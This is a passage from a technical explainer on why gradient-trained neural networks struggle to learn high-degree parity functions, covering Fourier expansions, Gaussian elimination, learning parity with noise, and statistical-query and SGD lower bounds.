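# Why neural networks fail to learn high-degree parity within a fixed training budget

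## What parity rules are and what counts as learning one

A parity rule sorts strings of bits by whether a chosen group of positions holds an even or an odd number of ones. Engineers use such rules to detect errors, since a parity bit sent with a block of data reveals whether a single bit changed on the way. Machine learning researchers study parity rules because they can be stated briefly but are hard for neural networks to learn from examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights in small steps so that the output fits the examples better. Networks learn parities of two, three or four bits this way, but training time rises steeply with each additional bit. Beyond a modest number of bits, a training run of fixed length ends with accuracy no better than chance.

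A small network can represent a high-degree parity rule exactly, a few dozen examples are often enough to identify it, and standard linear algebra recovers it almost instantly when the labels are clean. That leaves the training process as the explanation for networks' failure to learn it, so the definitions below distinguish what a network can express, what the data determine, and what a method can find.

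### The rule, in two notations

A parity rule takes $d$ input bits and assigns a label that depends only on the bits in a set of positions $S$, called the *support*. The *degree* $k$ is the number of positions in $S$. With bits written as 0 and 1, the label is 0 if the sum of the bits in $S$ is even and 1 if it is odd. When $k = 2$, this is exclusive-or (XOR).

Most of the theory uses a second notation, which replaces 0 by $+1$ and 1 by $-1$. Adding bits then turns into multiplying signs, and the rule becomes a plain product:

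$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

Let $d = 4$ and $S = \{1, 2, 4\}$, so $k = 3$. The input 1011 has the bits 1, 0 and 1 at the relevant positions. Two of these are ones, an even number, so the label is 0. In signs, the same input is $(-1, +1, -1, -1)$, and the product over positions 1, 2 and 4 is $(-1)(+1)(-1) = +1$, the sign for "even". The bit at position 3 does not affect the label. Flipping any one of the other three bits changes the sign of exactly one factor, so the label flips whatever the remaining bits are.

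The next table runs through all eight settings of the relevant bits.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_4$ | $x_1 x_2$ | label $x_1 x_2 x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | + | − |
| + | − | + | − | − |
| + | − | − | − | + |
| − | + | + | − | − |
| − | + | − | − | + |
| − | − | + | + | + |
| − | − | − | + | − |

The column for $x_1$ agrees with the label in four rows out of eight. So does the product $x_1 x_2$, even though it contains two of the three correct positions, and so does the product over every other proper subset of the support. Someone who has worked out all but one of the relevant positions therefore predicts the label no better than someone who has worked out none. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) argue that parity is hard mainly because a learner who guesses a set of positions and measures its correlation with the label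 gets no hint about which positions were right unless the whole guess is right.

The *average sensitivity* of a rule is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all inputs. A parity of $k$ bits has average sensitivity $k$, because flipping any of those bits always changes the output and flipping any other bit never does. Only the parity of all $d$ input bits and its negation reach the maximum of $d$.

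A related measure flips every input bit independently with some probability $\eta$ and asks how often the label changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the answer for a parity of degree $k$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (1 - 2\eta)^k\right).$$

If each bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping, a degree-3 label changes about 3 percent of the time and a degree-50 label about 32 percent of the time.

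Theorists also sort parities by how $k$ behaves as $d$ grows. In a *sparse* parity, $k$ stays small. In a *dense* parity, both $k$ and $d - k$ grow, as with $k = d/2$. The *full* parity has $k = d$, and *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) adds the "almost-full" case, which includes all but a fixed number of positions. These terms strictly describe families of problems, though calling a single experiment with 3 relevant bits out of 50 "sparse" is harmless. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible supports of size $k$, an enormous number when $k$ is near $d/2$ but exactly one when $k = d$. An argument that learning is hard because the right support is one of many therefore does not apply to the full parity.

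### Orthogonality and the Fourier expansion

The coincidence in the table, agreement on exactly half the rows, is a general fact about any two different parities on uniformly random bits. Multiplying $\chi_S$ by $\chi_T$ cancels every position they share, because $x_i^2 = 1$, and leaves the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If $S \neq T$ there is at least one such position; the bits are independent and each averages to zero, so

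$$\mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S(x)\chi_T(x)] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\prod_{i \in S \triangle T} x_i\Big] = \prod_{i \in S \triangle T} \mathbb{E}[x_i] = 0 .$$

Here $S \triangle T$ is the set of positions that belong to exactly one of $S$ and $T$. If $S = T$, the product of the two parities is always 1. Mathematicians call two functions *orthogonal* when their product averages to zero, by analogy with perpendicular vectors.

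The analogy is exact enough to be useful. There are $2^d$ subsets of the positions, hence $2^d$ parities (counting the empty one, which is constantly 1). A function on $d$ bits is a list of $2^d$ values. So the parities form a complete set of perpendicular axes for the space of all such functions, and every function $f$ is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\, \chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\chi_S(x)] .$$

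This is the *Fourier expansion* of $f$. The weight $\hat f(S)$ is the *Fourier coefficient* of $f$ at $S$, which is the correlation between $f$ and the parity on $S$. For example, the logical AND of two bits, in sign notation, is $\frac12 + \frac12 x_1 + \frac12 x_2 - \frac12 x_1 x_2$. Its four squared coefficients add up to 1, as they do for any function with values $\pm 1$ (Parseval's identity). The average sensitivity of $f$ equals the sum of $|S|\,\hat f(S)^2$ over all subsets $S$, which is 1 for AND.

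The squared coefficients of AND sum to one and are spread over several subsets, including the single bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, so each of those bits correlates with the answer. A parity has a nonzero coefficient on only one subset, so a method that builds up a rule from simpler correlations has none to start from.

### Can a network express it?

Yes, and cheaply. The standard building block is the ReLU unit, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (its bias) and outputs the result if positive, zero otherwise. Write $[z]_+ = \max(0, z)$. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, write out a network with a single hidden layer of $k + 1$ such units that computes any chosen parity of degree $k$ with no error at all:

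$$N(x) = \Big[k + 1 - \sum_{i \in S} x_i\Big]_+ + \sum_{j=1}^{k} 4j(-1)^j \Big[k + 1 - 2j - \sum_{i \in S} x_i\Big]_+ .$$

The trick is that parity depends on the relevant bits only through their sum. If $m$ of them equal $-1$, the sum is $k - 2m$, and the network reduces to a function of one whole number:

$$[2m + 1]_+ - 4[2m - 1]_+ + 8[2m - 3]_+ - 12[2m - 5]_+ + \dots$$

At $m = 0$ only the leading unit is active and the output is 1. At $m = 1$ the output is $3 - 4 = -1$, at $m = 2$ it is $5 - 12 + 8 = 1$, and at $m = 3$ it is $7 - 20 + 24 - 12 = -1$. As $m$ increases, each new unit that switches on reverses the slope of the line, so the output zigzags through alternating values of 1 and $-1$.

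The weights are also moderate in size, with a length of at most $6k^{3/2}$ when listed as one vector. Adding a constant term at the output would remove the need for one unit, leaving a width of $k$, which Barak and colleagues treat as the minimum. A single unit of a less conventional kind, whose output is a sine wave, can also represent a parity.

Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers need more than polynomially many gates to compute the parity of all their inputs, as complexity theorists proved in the 1980s. ReLU networks don't have this limit because each unit can sum all the inputs at once. So when a network of adequate width fails to learn a parity, the cause is not a lack of capacity.

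### Do the data determine it?

Suppose the degree is known and the labels are correct. A wrong candidate $\chi_T$ agrees with the true label on exactly half of all inputs (orthogonality again), so each random example eliminates it with probability one half. After $m$ examples the expected number of wrong candidates still standing is

$$\frac{\binom{d}{k} - 1}{2^m} .$$

This drops below 1 once $m$ reaches about $\log_2 \binom{d}{k}$, and ten more examples bring it below 0.001. No method can identify the true candidate with far fewer examples, because each label gives at most one bit of information about which candidate is true.

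A learner needs few examples to rule out nearly all the wrong candidates. For 3 relevant bits among 50, there are 19,600 candidates, and about 14 examples reduce the expected number of wrong ones to one. For 10 among 100, there are roughly $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ candidates, but 44 examples achieve the same reduction. Barak and colleagues give the number of examples needed as roughly $k \log d$. If the degree is also unknown, there are $2^d$ candidates, and a little over $d$ examples are enough. If the learner knows that $k = d$, the full parity is the only candidate and no data are needed.

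But "determine" means only that a single candidate fits, not that it can be found quickly. At a million subsets per second, checking every ten-bit support among 100 positions would take about 200 days, while checking every three-bit support among 50 positions would take a fiftieth of a second.

### Can a method find it?

When the labels are clean, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, works much better than search. In 0/1 notation, the unknown $s_i$ is 1 if position $i$ belongs to the support and 0 if not. The label is then $s_1 b_1 + \dots + s_d b_d$, in arithmetic on 0 and 1 where $1 + 1 = 0$. Each example gives a linear equation in the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the resulting system.

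Here are four examples from the rule above, with $S = \{1, 2, 4\}$:

| input | label | equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 0 | $s_1 + s_3 + s_4 = 0$ |
| 0110 | 1 | $s_2 + s_3 = 1$ |
| 1100 | 0 | $s_1 + s_2 = 0$ |
| 0011 | 1 | $s_3 + s_4 = 1$ |

Adding the first and last equations cancels $s_3$ and $s_4$ and gives $s_1 = 1$. The equation for 1100 then gives $s_2 = 1$, the one for 0110 gives $s_3 = 0$, and the last gives $s_4 = 1$. The support is $\{1, 2, 4\}$, as expected.

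A few more than $d$ random examples generally suffice for Gaussian elimination, and the computation grows roughly as $d^3$. Neither depends on $k$, so a full parity is no harder for elimination than a two-bit one. The difficulty neural networks have with high degree therefore comes from their learning method rather than from the noise-free problem itself.

If the last label in the table is wrong, 0 instead of 1, the same calculation gives $s_1 = 0$, $s_2 = 0$, $s_3 = 1$, $s_4 = 1$. This implies a support of $\{3, 4\}$, which shares only one position with the true support. The four equations in four unknowns still have a consistent solution, so nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

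Dropping the bad example would fix this, but we can't tell which one it is. With many examples and random errors, the problem gets worse because elimination adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the error rate of a sum of $t$ labels as $\frac12(1 - (1 - 2\eta)^t)$, which is Zhao's formula for noisy inputs with $t$ in place of $k$. At 5 percent noise, a sum of ten labels is wrong 33 percent of the time. With 100 unknowns, elimination typically combines about 50 equations to isolate one of them, and the result is wrong 49.7 percent of the time.

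Cryptographers call the noisy problem *learning parity with noise*, and better algorithms for it try to add fewer equations. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, explain the best-known one, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. It cuts the $d$ positions into about $\frac12 \log d$ blocks, sorts the examples into groups that agree on the last block, and adds one member of each group to the others, which zeroes that block. It then repeats this for the next block. Each round at most doubles the number of original equations in each sum, so the final sums contain about $\sqrt d$ of them instead of a number proportional to $d$. This leaves enough signal for a majority vote over many such sums to recover each bit of the support. The algorithm needs a very large number of examples because each group must have several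 members. Both the number of examples and the running time grow as $2^{O(d / \log d)}$, only slightly better than trying all $2^d$ supports. A later variant by Lyubashevsky needs far fewer examples but runs more slowly. According to Kothari and colleagues, nobody has improved on these two results in over 20 years.

The *noisy-parity conjecture* holds that no fast algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states a standard version: for a fixed noise rate between 0 and one half, and a support drawn uniformly from all subsets, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers the support with constant probability for all large $d$. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that a stronger version is also widely conjectured, in which the problem stays hard even when the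 noise rate falls to about $1/\sqrt d$.

A sparse support makes the task easier, since trying every subset of size $k$ takes time of order $d^k$ instead of $2^d$. The conjecture for that case is that nothing does fundamentally better. Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, state it as the absence of any algorithm with running time $d^{o(k)}$, meaning an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$, even with unlimited examples. (The literature also has a "sparse" noisy parity problem in which each *input* contains only $k$ ones. That is a different problem.)

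Most of the evidence for the conjecture is that attacks on the problem remain slow, even though cryptographers have built encryption schemes on it and so given people a strong reason to attack it. Some proofs tie its hardness to other problems, but they are weaker than those for its close relative, learning with errors, which is the basis of lattice cryptography. The reduction by Aggarwal and colleagues reaches the low noise rates that public-key encryption needs, but only by assuming that two decoding problems are hard at the same time, which they describe as a non-standard assumption.

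Noisy labels matter even though most experiments with neural networks use clean ones, because network training works with averages over examples, and averages tolerate noise well. Flipping each label with probability $\eta$ only multiplies every correlation with the label by $1 - 2\eta$. A training method that learned all parities quickly through such averages would very likely learn noisy ones quickly too, and the conjecture would be false. In the statistical query model, which restricts a learner to approximate averages, the difficulty can be proved without any conjecture. Elimination avoids this difficulty because it uses the exact label of each example, which is also why a single wrong label ruins it.

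### Gradient descent and its budget

Training starts from random weights; *initialisation* means the distribution they come from. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $f(x; \theta)$ for the network's output. A loss function $\ell$ scores how badly the output fits the label $y$, and the gradient of the loss, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way. In practice each step uses a batch of $B$ examples:

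$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i; \theta_t)\big),$$

where the learning rate $\gamma$ sets the step size. Averaging over the whole input distribution instead of a batch gives the *population gradient*, which the batch average estimates with a random error of order $1/\sqrt B$.

For a parity this quantity has a simple reading. Under the correlation loss, $\ell = -y f$, the entry of the population gradient for a weight $\theta_j$ is

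$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\chi_S(x)\, \frac{\partial f(x; \theta)}{\partial \theta_j}\Big] .$$

Apart from the minus sign, that is the Fourier coefficient of $\partial f / \partial \theta_j$ at $S$. The useful part of each step is therefore only as large as the correlation between the hidden parity and the network's derivatives. If that correlation is $10^{-6}$, distinguishing it from sampling error takes on the order of $10^{12}$ examples, whether in one batch or spread over many steps.

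How to test whether a network has learned the rule depends on whether its training examples are *fresh* or *reused*. With fresh examples, every batch is new, so the network cannot succeed by memorising, and its accuracy on the next batch is a valid test. With reused examples, the network trains on a fixed set many times. It can then fit every training label and still be at chance on new inputs, so it has to be tested on separate data.

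Chance accuracy for a parity is 50 percent, because the two labels are equally common on uniform inputs. A method achieves *weak* learning if it beats chance by a margin that shrinks no faster than some power of $1/d$, and *strong* learning if its accuracy approaches 100 percent. Some theorems concern only weak learning, for which positive results are easier to get. A proof that weak learning is impossible also rules out strong learning.

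Experimenters have to pick a cut-off for what counts as learning. In their tests with fresh batches, Barak and colleagues counted a setup as successful if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least a fifth of 25 random runs reached 100 percent accuracy on a check of 8,192 examples. The successful runs took at most 100,000 steps. A limit on steps, examples or arithmetic operations is the *training budget*, and the highest degree a setup learns within it is its *learnability frontier*. The frontier therefore depends on the budget. For most of the networks Barak and colleagues trained, accuracy stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose abruptly, so if a run is still at 50 percent when the budget runs out, the accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether it was close to success or would never have got there.

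## Lower bounds for a parity hidden in a large family

A lower bound proves that every learner of some type needs at least a certain number of steps or examples, so it can show that a run still at chance accuracy could not have succeeded within its budget. The oldest lower bounds for parity apply when the support is drawn at random from a large family, such as all $\binom{d}{k}$ supports of size $k$, and the learner sees the data only through averages. Because parities are orthogonal, a single average can separate only a few supports from the rest, so the learner has to work through the family a few supports at a time.

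### Learning from approximate averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s to describe learners that use overall statistics of the data rather than individual examples. Boix-Adserà gives a formal version in *Average-case statistical query algorithms*. The learner queries an oracle with a function $\phi(x, y)$ of an example and its label, with values between $-1$ and 1. The oracle returns a number within a tolerance $\tau$ of the true average of $\phi$. The learner may base each query on earlier answers. The errors need not be random, so the oracle may always return the least helpful number that the tolerance allows.

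Anyone with enough examples can simulate the oracle. Answering queries to within a tolerance of $\tau$ requires about $1/\tau^2$ examples, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of queries.

The bound for parities takes only a few lines. Since the label is $+1$ or $-1$, any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

$$\phi(x, y) = a(x) + y\, b(x), \qquad a(x) = \frac{\phi(x,1) + \phi(x,-1)}{2}, \qquad b(x) = \frac{\phi(x,1) - \phi(x,-1)}{2} .$$

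If the hidden parity is $\chi_S$, the true average is

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x, \chi_S(x))] = \mathbb{E}_x[a(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[b(x)\chi_S(x)] = \mathbb{E}_x[a(x)] + \hat b(S) .$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_x[a(x)]$ is the same for every candidate, so all the information about the support is in $\hat b(S)$, the Fourier coefficient of $b$ at $S$. The values of $b$ also lie between $-1$ and 1, and Parseval's identity, in its form for general functions, gives

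$$\sum_S \hat b(S)^2 = \mathbb{E}_x[b(x)^2] \le 1 .$$

Suppose $M$ supports have coefficients larger than $\tau$ in absolute value. Together they contribute more than $M\tau^2$ to the sum, so $M$ is less than $1/\tau^2$. For every other support, $\mathbb{E}_x[a(x)]$ lies within the tolerance, so the oracle may return it. The learner can compute this value without any data, and receiving it rules out only those $M$ supports.

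If there are $N$ candidate parities, at least $N - q/\tau^2$ remain after $q$ uninformative answers, so a learner who must be sure of the support needs about $N\tau^2$ queries. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because as long as every answer is the uninformative one, the learner could have written the whole list of queries in advance.

For $d = 50$, the minimum number of queries comes out as follows.

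| degree $k$ | candidates | queries at $\tau = 0.1$ | queries at $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 196 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 21,000 | 212 |
| 10 | 10.3 billion | 103 million | 1.0 million |
| 25 | 126 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 12.6 billion |

A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries needed but raises the number of examples needed per query by the same factor, so their product stays at about $N$ or more. For small $k$, this product grows roughly as $d^k$, a rate that gradient descent on ordinary networks can approach.

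Aiming only to beat chance makes the problem little easier. A final guess $h$ with values $\pm 1$ has accuracy $\frac12 + \frac12 \hat h(S)$, so 55 percent accuracy requires $\hat h(S) \ge 0.1$. By Parseval again, no single guess achieves this for more than 100 supports. A learner that has received only uninformative answers therefore stays below 55 percent accuracy on nearly all of the 126 trillion candidates.

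### The same count for gradients

Each entry of the population gradient is an average over examples, so Boix-Adserà treats a step of gradient descent as one query per weight. A network with a million weights makes $10^{11}$ queries in 100,000 steps. With batches of 1,000 examples, the sampling error is about 0.03, and a query with that tolerance can exclude about 1,000 candidates. Together, the queries can exclude about 100 trillion candidates, slightly fewer than the 126 trillion possible supports for $k = 25$ and $d = 50$.

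That margin is surprisingly narrow, but the count greatly overstates how many candidates training would exclude, because it assumes that every weight at every step excludes a new set. A network's derivatives barely change from one step to the next, so a real run would mostly exclude the same candidates repeatedly.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, avoid this bookkeeping by asking how much the gradient depends on the target at all. Let $\mathcal H$ be the family of possible targets and $F_h(w)$ the average loss at weights $w$ when $h$ supplies the labels. Their measure is the variance of the gradient over a random choice of $h$:

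$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal H, F, w) = \mathbb{E}_h \big\| \nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla F_{h'}(w) \big\|^2 \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal H|} .$$

The inequality holds when the targets are orthogonal. The quantity $G(w)^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared norm of the gradient of the network's output.

For the squared loss, the proof starts by writing $p(x)$ for the network's output and $g(x)$ for its derivatives with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss is

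$$\mathbb{E}_x[(p(x) - h(x))\, g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_x[p(x) g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h(x) g(x)] .$$

Only the term $\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)g(x)]$ involves the target. As with the correlation loss, its entry for weight $j$ is the correlation between $h$ and $g_j$. Over an orthogonal family, the squares of these correlations sum to at most $\mathbb{E}_x[g_j(x)^2]$, so their average is at most $\mathbb{E}_x[g_j(x)^2]/|\mathcal H|$. Summing these bounds over the weights gives the overall bound. Classification losses such as the hinge loss, which penalises outputs on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it, need the earlier split into $a$ and $b$.

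The bound depends on the architecture only through $G$, so adding depth or width doesn't avoid it. For the family of all $2^{30}$ parities on 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most $G/32{,}768$, and a batch would need around a billion examples to bring the sampling error down to that level. The full gradient can still be large enough to move the weights a long way, but it moves them in almost the same direction whichever parity generated the labels.

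Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this experimentally. They drew the support uniformly from all subsets of the $d$ positions and trained a network on uniformly random inputs with the hinge loss. The network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, more than enough to represent any of these parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as $d$ grew. At around $d = 30$, where a typical support has 15 positions, the network did no better than chance within what they considered a reasonable time.

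Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, cite this result, along with experiments from 2020 and 2022, as strong evidence that standard networks have trouble with parities. But when the support is a random subset, the input length, the degree and the number of candidates all rise together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the network fail.

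A gradient that hardly depends on the target doesn't by itself prove that training fails, either. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. A proof of failure has to assume something that hides the small differences between the gradients for different parities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the learner receives each gradient with an arbitrary error, which can be far smaller than machine precision.

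### Cross-predictability

Abbe and Sandon replace the arbitrary error with random noise and allow the targets to be correlated. They measure a family by its *cross-predictability*: draw two targets $F$ and $F'$ independently, square their correlation, and average over the draws:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F, F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[F(x) F'(x)]\big)^2\Big] .$$

Two parities have correlation 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability of a random parity of degree $k$ is the probability of drawing the same support twice, $1/\binom{d}{k}$. With $d = 50$ bits, it is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for $k = 3$ and $8 \times 10^{-15}$ for $k = 25$.

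Their failure theorem concerns *noisy gradient descent*. Each step averages the gradient over $m$ fresh examples, cuts off entries beyond a limit $A$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Whatever the architecture and the starting weights, the final accuracy on a random target satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \le \frac12 + \frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac1m + \mathrm{CP}\Big)^{1/4} .$$

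Abbe and Sandon call $J$ the *junk flow*. It is the sum, over all training steps, of the learning rate times the length of the expected gradient when every label is replaced with a coin flip. With $P$ weights, $T$ steps and a constant learning rate $\gamma$, $J$ is at most $\gamma T A \sqrt P$.

The proof compares training on the real labels with training on random labels, which carry no information about the parity. At each step the two gradients differ slightly, and the added noise hides most of the difference. The remaining differences add up over the steps, and accuracy can exceed chance by at most their total.

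If the network size, the number of steps, $1/\sigma$ and the other settings all grow polynomially in $d$, full-gradient training can learn random parities of degree $k$ only if $k$ stays bounded. Abbe and Sandon also prove a sharper version for a support drawn from all $2^d$ subsets. For large enough $d$, training for fewer than $2^{d/10}$ steps with noise of variance at least $2^{-d/10}$ reaches an accuracy of at most $\frac12 + 2^{-d/10}$, given similar limits on the learning rate and the gradients.

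These bounds describe asymptotic growth and explain little at the sizes people have tested. For $d = 30$, $2^{d/10}$ is 8 steps, and it reaches a billion only at $d = 300$. The $1/m$ term also weakens the bound. With batches of 1,000 it equals 0.001, which is 20 times the cross-predictability of 3-bit parities on 50 inputs. Raising the degree from 3 to 25 therefore barely changes the bound, even though it multiplies the number of candidates by more than six billion. The theorem is informative when gradients are nearly exact, which they are not at ordinary batch sizes.

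Cross-predictability is also a rather imprecise measure of difficulty. Boix-Adserà proves that a single query can separate at most a fraction $\sqrt{\mathrm{CP}}/\tau^2$ of the targets from pure noise. For 3-bit parities on 50 inputs at $\tau = 0.1$, this bound is 71 percent, while counting directly with Parseval gives a bound of half a percent. High cross-predictability also doesn't guarantee that learning is easy. In Boix-Adserà's counterexample, half of the family consists of parities and the other half of functions that equal $-1$ on every input but one. The family's cross-predictability is about one quarter because the near-constant functions resemble each other, but the parities in it are just as hard to find.

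### Which premises matter

Abbe and Sandon describe how a designer could build a counterexample to their theorem if any of its conditions were dropped. A network of unlimited size could contain a separate section for every possible target. With unlimited steps, the weights could drift until they reached the answer by chance. An enormous learning rate, or enormous derivatives, could amplify a tiny signal. Without noise, parts of the network could start exactly at a local maximum, where the slightest push from the data would grow over time. None of this resembles ordinary training, so the conditions do little to limit the theorem's use in practice.

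The noise condition is also mild, since exponentially small noise is enough. This noise is different from the label noise that defeats Gaussian elimination. Elimination would still work if the labels had only this much noise.

All the bounds so far also depend on the inputs being uniformly random. If each bit independently has mean $\mu$ instead of zero, two parities whose supports differ in $r$ positions have correlation $\mu^r$. With $\mu = 0.5$, replacing one position in the support with another leaves a correlation of 0.25, so a nearly correct guess would do better than chance.

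Batch size turns out to matter most, together with the precision of the arithmetic. The usual name for training on batches, or on one example at a time, is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, study SGD with batches of $b$ examples and gradient entries between $-1$ and 1, rounded to multiples of $\rho$. They prove that:

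- if $b\rho < 1/8$, SGD on a suitable network can do anything that any learner can do with examples, at a polynomial cost;
- if $b\rho^2$ exceeds a constant times a logarithmic factor, SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries.

They leave the range in between unresolved.

One example changes a batch average by about $1/b$. If the rounding is finer than that, a learner can extract details of individual examples from the average. Suppose the learner queries the share of the batch that starts with a certain string of bits and, for each later position, the share that starts with the string and has a 1 there. Each exact answer is a whole number divided by $b$, so the learner can recover it despite a small rounding error. When several examples match the string, the learner extends it by one bit, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and repeats the queries on a new batch. When exactly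 one example matches, the answers give the rest of its bits and its label. About $d$ rounds of queries yield one complete example, and with enough complete examples the learner can find the parity by Gaussian elimination.

Coarse rounding with a large batch removes this information. The batch average then differs from the population average by less than the rounding error, so an SQ oracle could have returned everything the learner receives.

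For a batch of 1,000, SGD has its full power when $\rho$ is below 1/8,000, and only the power of statistical queries (SQ) when $\rho$ is above roughly 0.03 times a logarithmic factor. For gradient entries anywhere near 1, 32-bit arithmetic is far finer than 1/8,000, so the SQ bound doesn't strictly apply to much of ordinary training. However, the positive result only establishes that some network exploits this precision, and ordinary networks may not.

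### A network that learns parity by SGD

Abbe and Sandon had already built such a network for batches of a single example. They choose its starting weights carefully instead of at random, but the choice doesn't depend on which parity the network must learn. Some parts of the network carry out fixed computations and are designed so that SGD doesn't change their weights. Other parts serve as memory, with connections arranged so that the gradient on an example writes data by changing particular weights by controlled amounts. Together, these parts let the network run any polynomial-time algorithm using only the usual SGD updates. To learn parity, it can store examples and carry out Gaussian elimination on them.

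SGD makes no update when the network already predicts the label correctly, so the stored examples could be a biased sample. For general problems, Abbe and Sandon correct this bias by adding random bits to the input. Parity doesn't need the correction, because examples labelled 1 (in 0/1 notation) are enough to determine the support.

The construction still works with small errors in every weight at every step, as long as the errors shrink polynomially with $d$ and the number of steps. No SQ algorithm can learn parities efficiently with noise of that size. SGD succeeds where the full gradient fails because it uses one example at a time instead of an average over examples. Abbe and Sandon show that updating on the order of $d$ weights per step is sufficient, but that SGD fails in any polynomial number of steps if it updates many fewer than $d/\log d$ weights per step and stores each weight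 in $O(\log d)$ bits.

Nobody would train this network for any other purpose, but it is a counterexample to any theorem of the form "SGD cannot learn parities". A correct theorem has to exclude it, either by adding noise or by making assumptions about the architecture or the initialisation.

### Real noise is not adversarial

The SQ model can also be too pessimistic about ordinary SGD. An SQ oracle may erase any signal smaller than $\tau$ on every query. SGD's noise is the difference between the gradient on the current examples and the population gradient. It averages to zero, so a small signal can build up over many steps. Replacing the oracle's errors with Gaussian noise of a fixed size makes the lower bounds much weaker. In Boix-Adserà's bound on the accuracy, the term that grows with the number of queries contains the square root of the cross-predictability when the errors are adversarial,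 but its twelfth root when they are Gaussian. SGD noise differs from this Gaussian noise because it depends on the data, has different sizes in different directions, and changes as the weights change.

Barzilai and Shamir give an example in which this makes a large difference, using parities of degree 1. The target is one of the $d$ input bits, and the learner has to find out which. They prove that an SQ learner whose queries return vectors of averages, with an error of length up to $\tau$, needs at least $\frac12 \tau^2 d$ queries. For a million bits and $\tau = 0.1$, that is 5,000 queries. But Amid and Warmuth (2020) had already shown that SGD on a simple sparse network finds the bit in a number of steps proportional to $\log d$.

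The natural query is the label times the input, scaled to length 1. The entry for the correct bit is always $1/\sqrt d$, while every other entry is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. Averaging over a small multiple of $\log d$ examples makes the correct entry stand out. An adversary with an error budget of $\tau$ can erase that entry by concentrating the whole error on it, whereas sampling noise is spread over all the entries.

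### A bound for standard SGD

Barzilai and Shamir therefore prove lower bounds for SGD as it is used in practice, with one example per step and no added noise. The bounds apply to any network architecture that begins with a linear map $Wx$. The targets depend on the input only through its projections onto one unknown direction (a *single-index* model) or a few (a *multi-index* model).

Consider a network with a single hidden unit, whose weight vector after $T$ steps is

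$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t x_t ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the number $a_t$ depends on the error at step $t$. If the $a_t$ were constants and the inputs Gaussian, $w_T$ would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. Its alignment with the unknown direction (the cosine of the angle between them) would stay near $1/\sqrt d$. In real training the $a_t$ depend on the labels, and this adds a drift equal to the population gradient. For hard targets the drift is tiny as long as the alignment is small. The random walk keeps the alignment small for a very long time, and so the drift stays tiny too.

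To make this rigorous, Barzilai and Shamir must rule out rare, huge gradients that could move the weights a long way at once. They define a *gradient condition number*, which compares the largest possible squared gradient with respect to $Wx$ against its average square in the weakest direction, and require it to stay moderate. In Abbe and Sandon's contrived network, the condition number goes to infinity because the gradients of some memory units vanish. It is an open question whether it stays moderate for all standard networks.

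The general theorem leads to concrete bounds for three groups of targets, all with Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss.

The periodic targets are $\sin(u \cdot x)$ with an unknown vector $u$ of length $\sqrt d$. When a two-layer network is trained with a learning rate of at most $1/d$, its loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for $\exp(d^{1/3})$ steps, with high probability when $d$ is large. With $d = 100$ and an alignment of 0.1, the bound on the length of the population gradient is below $10^{-20}$. The guaranteed number of steps is only about 22,000 at $d = 1{,}000$, but the same proof works with any exponent below one half in place of one third.

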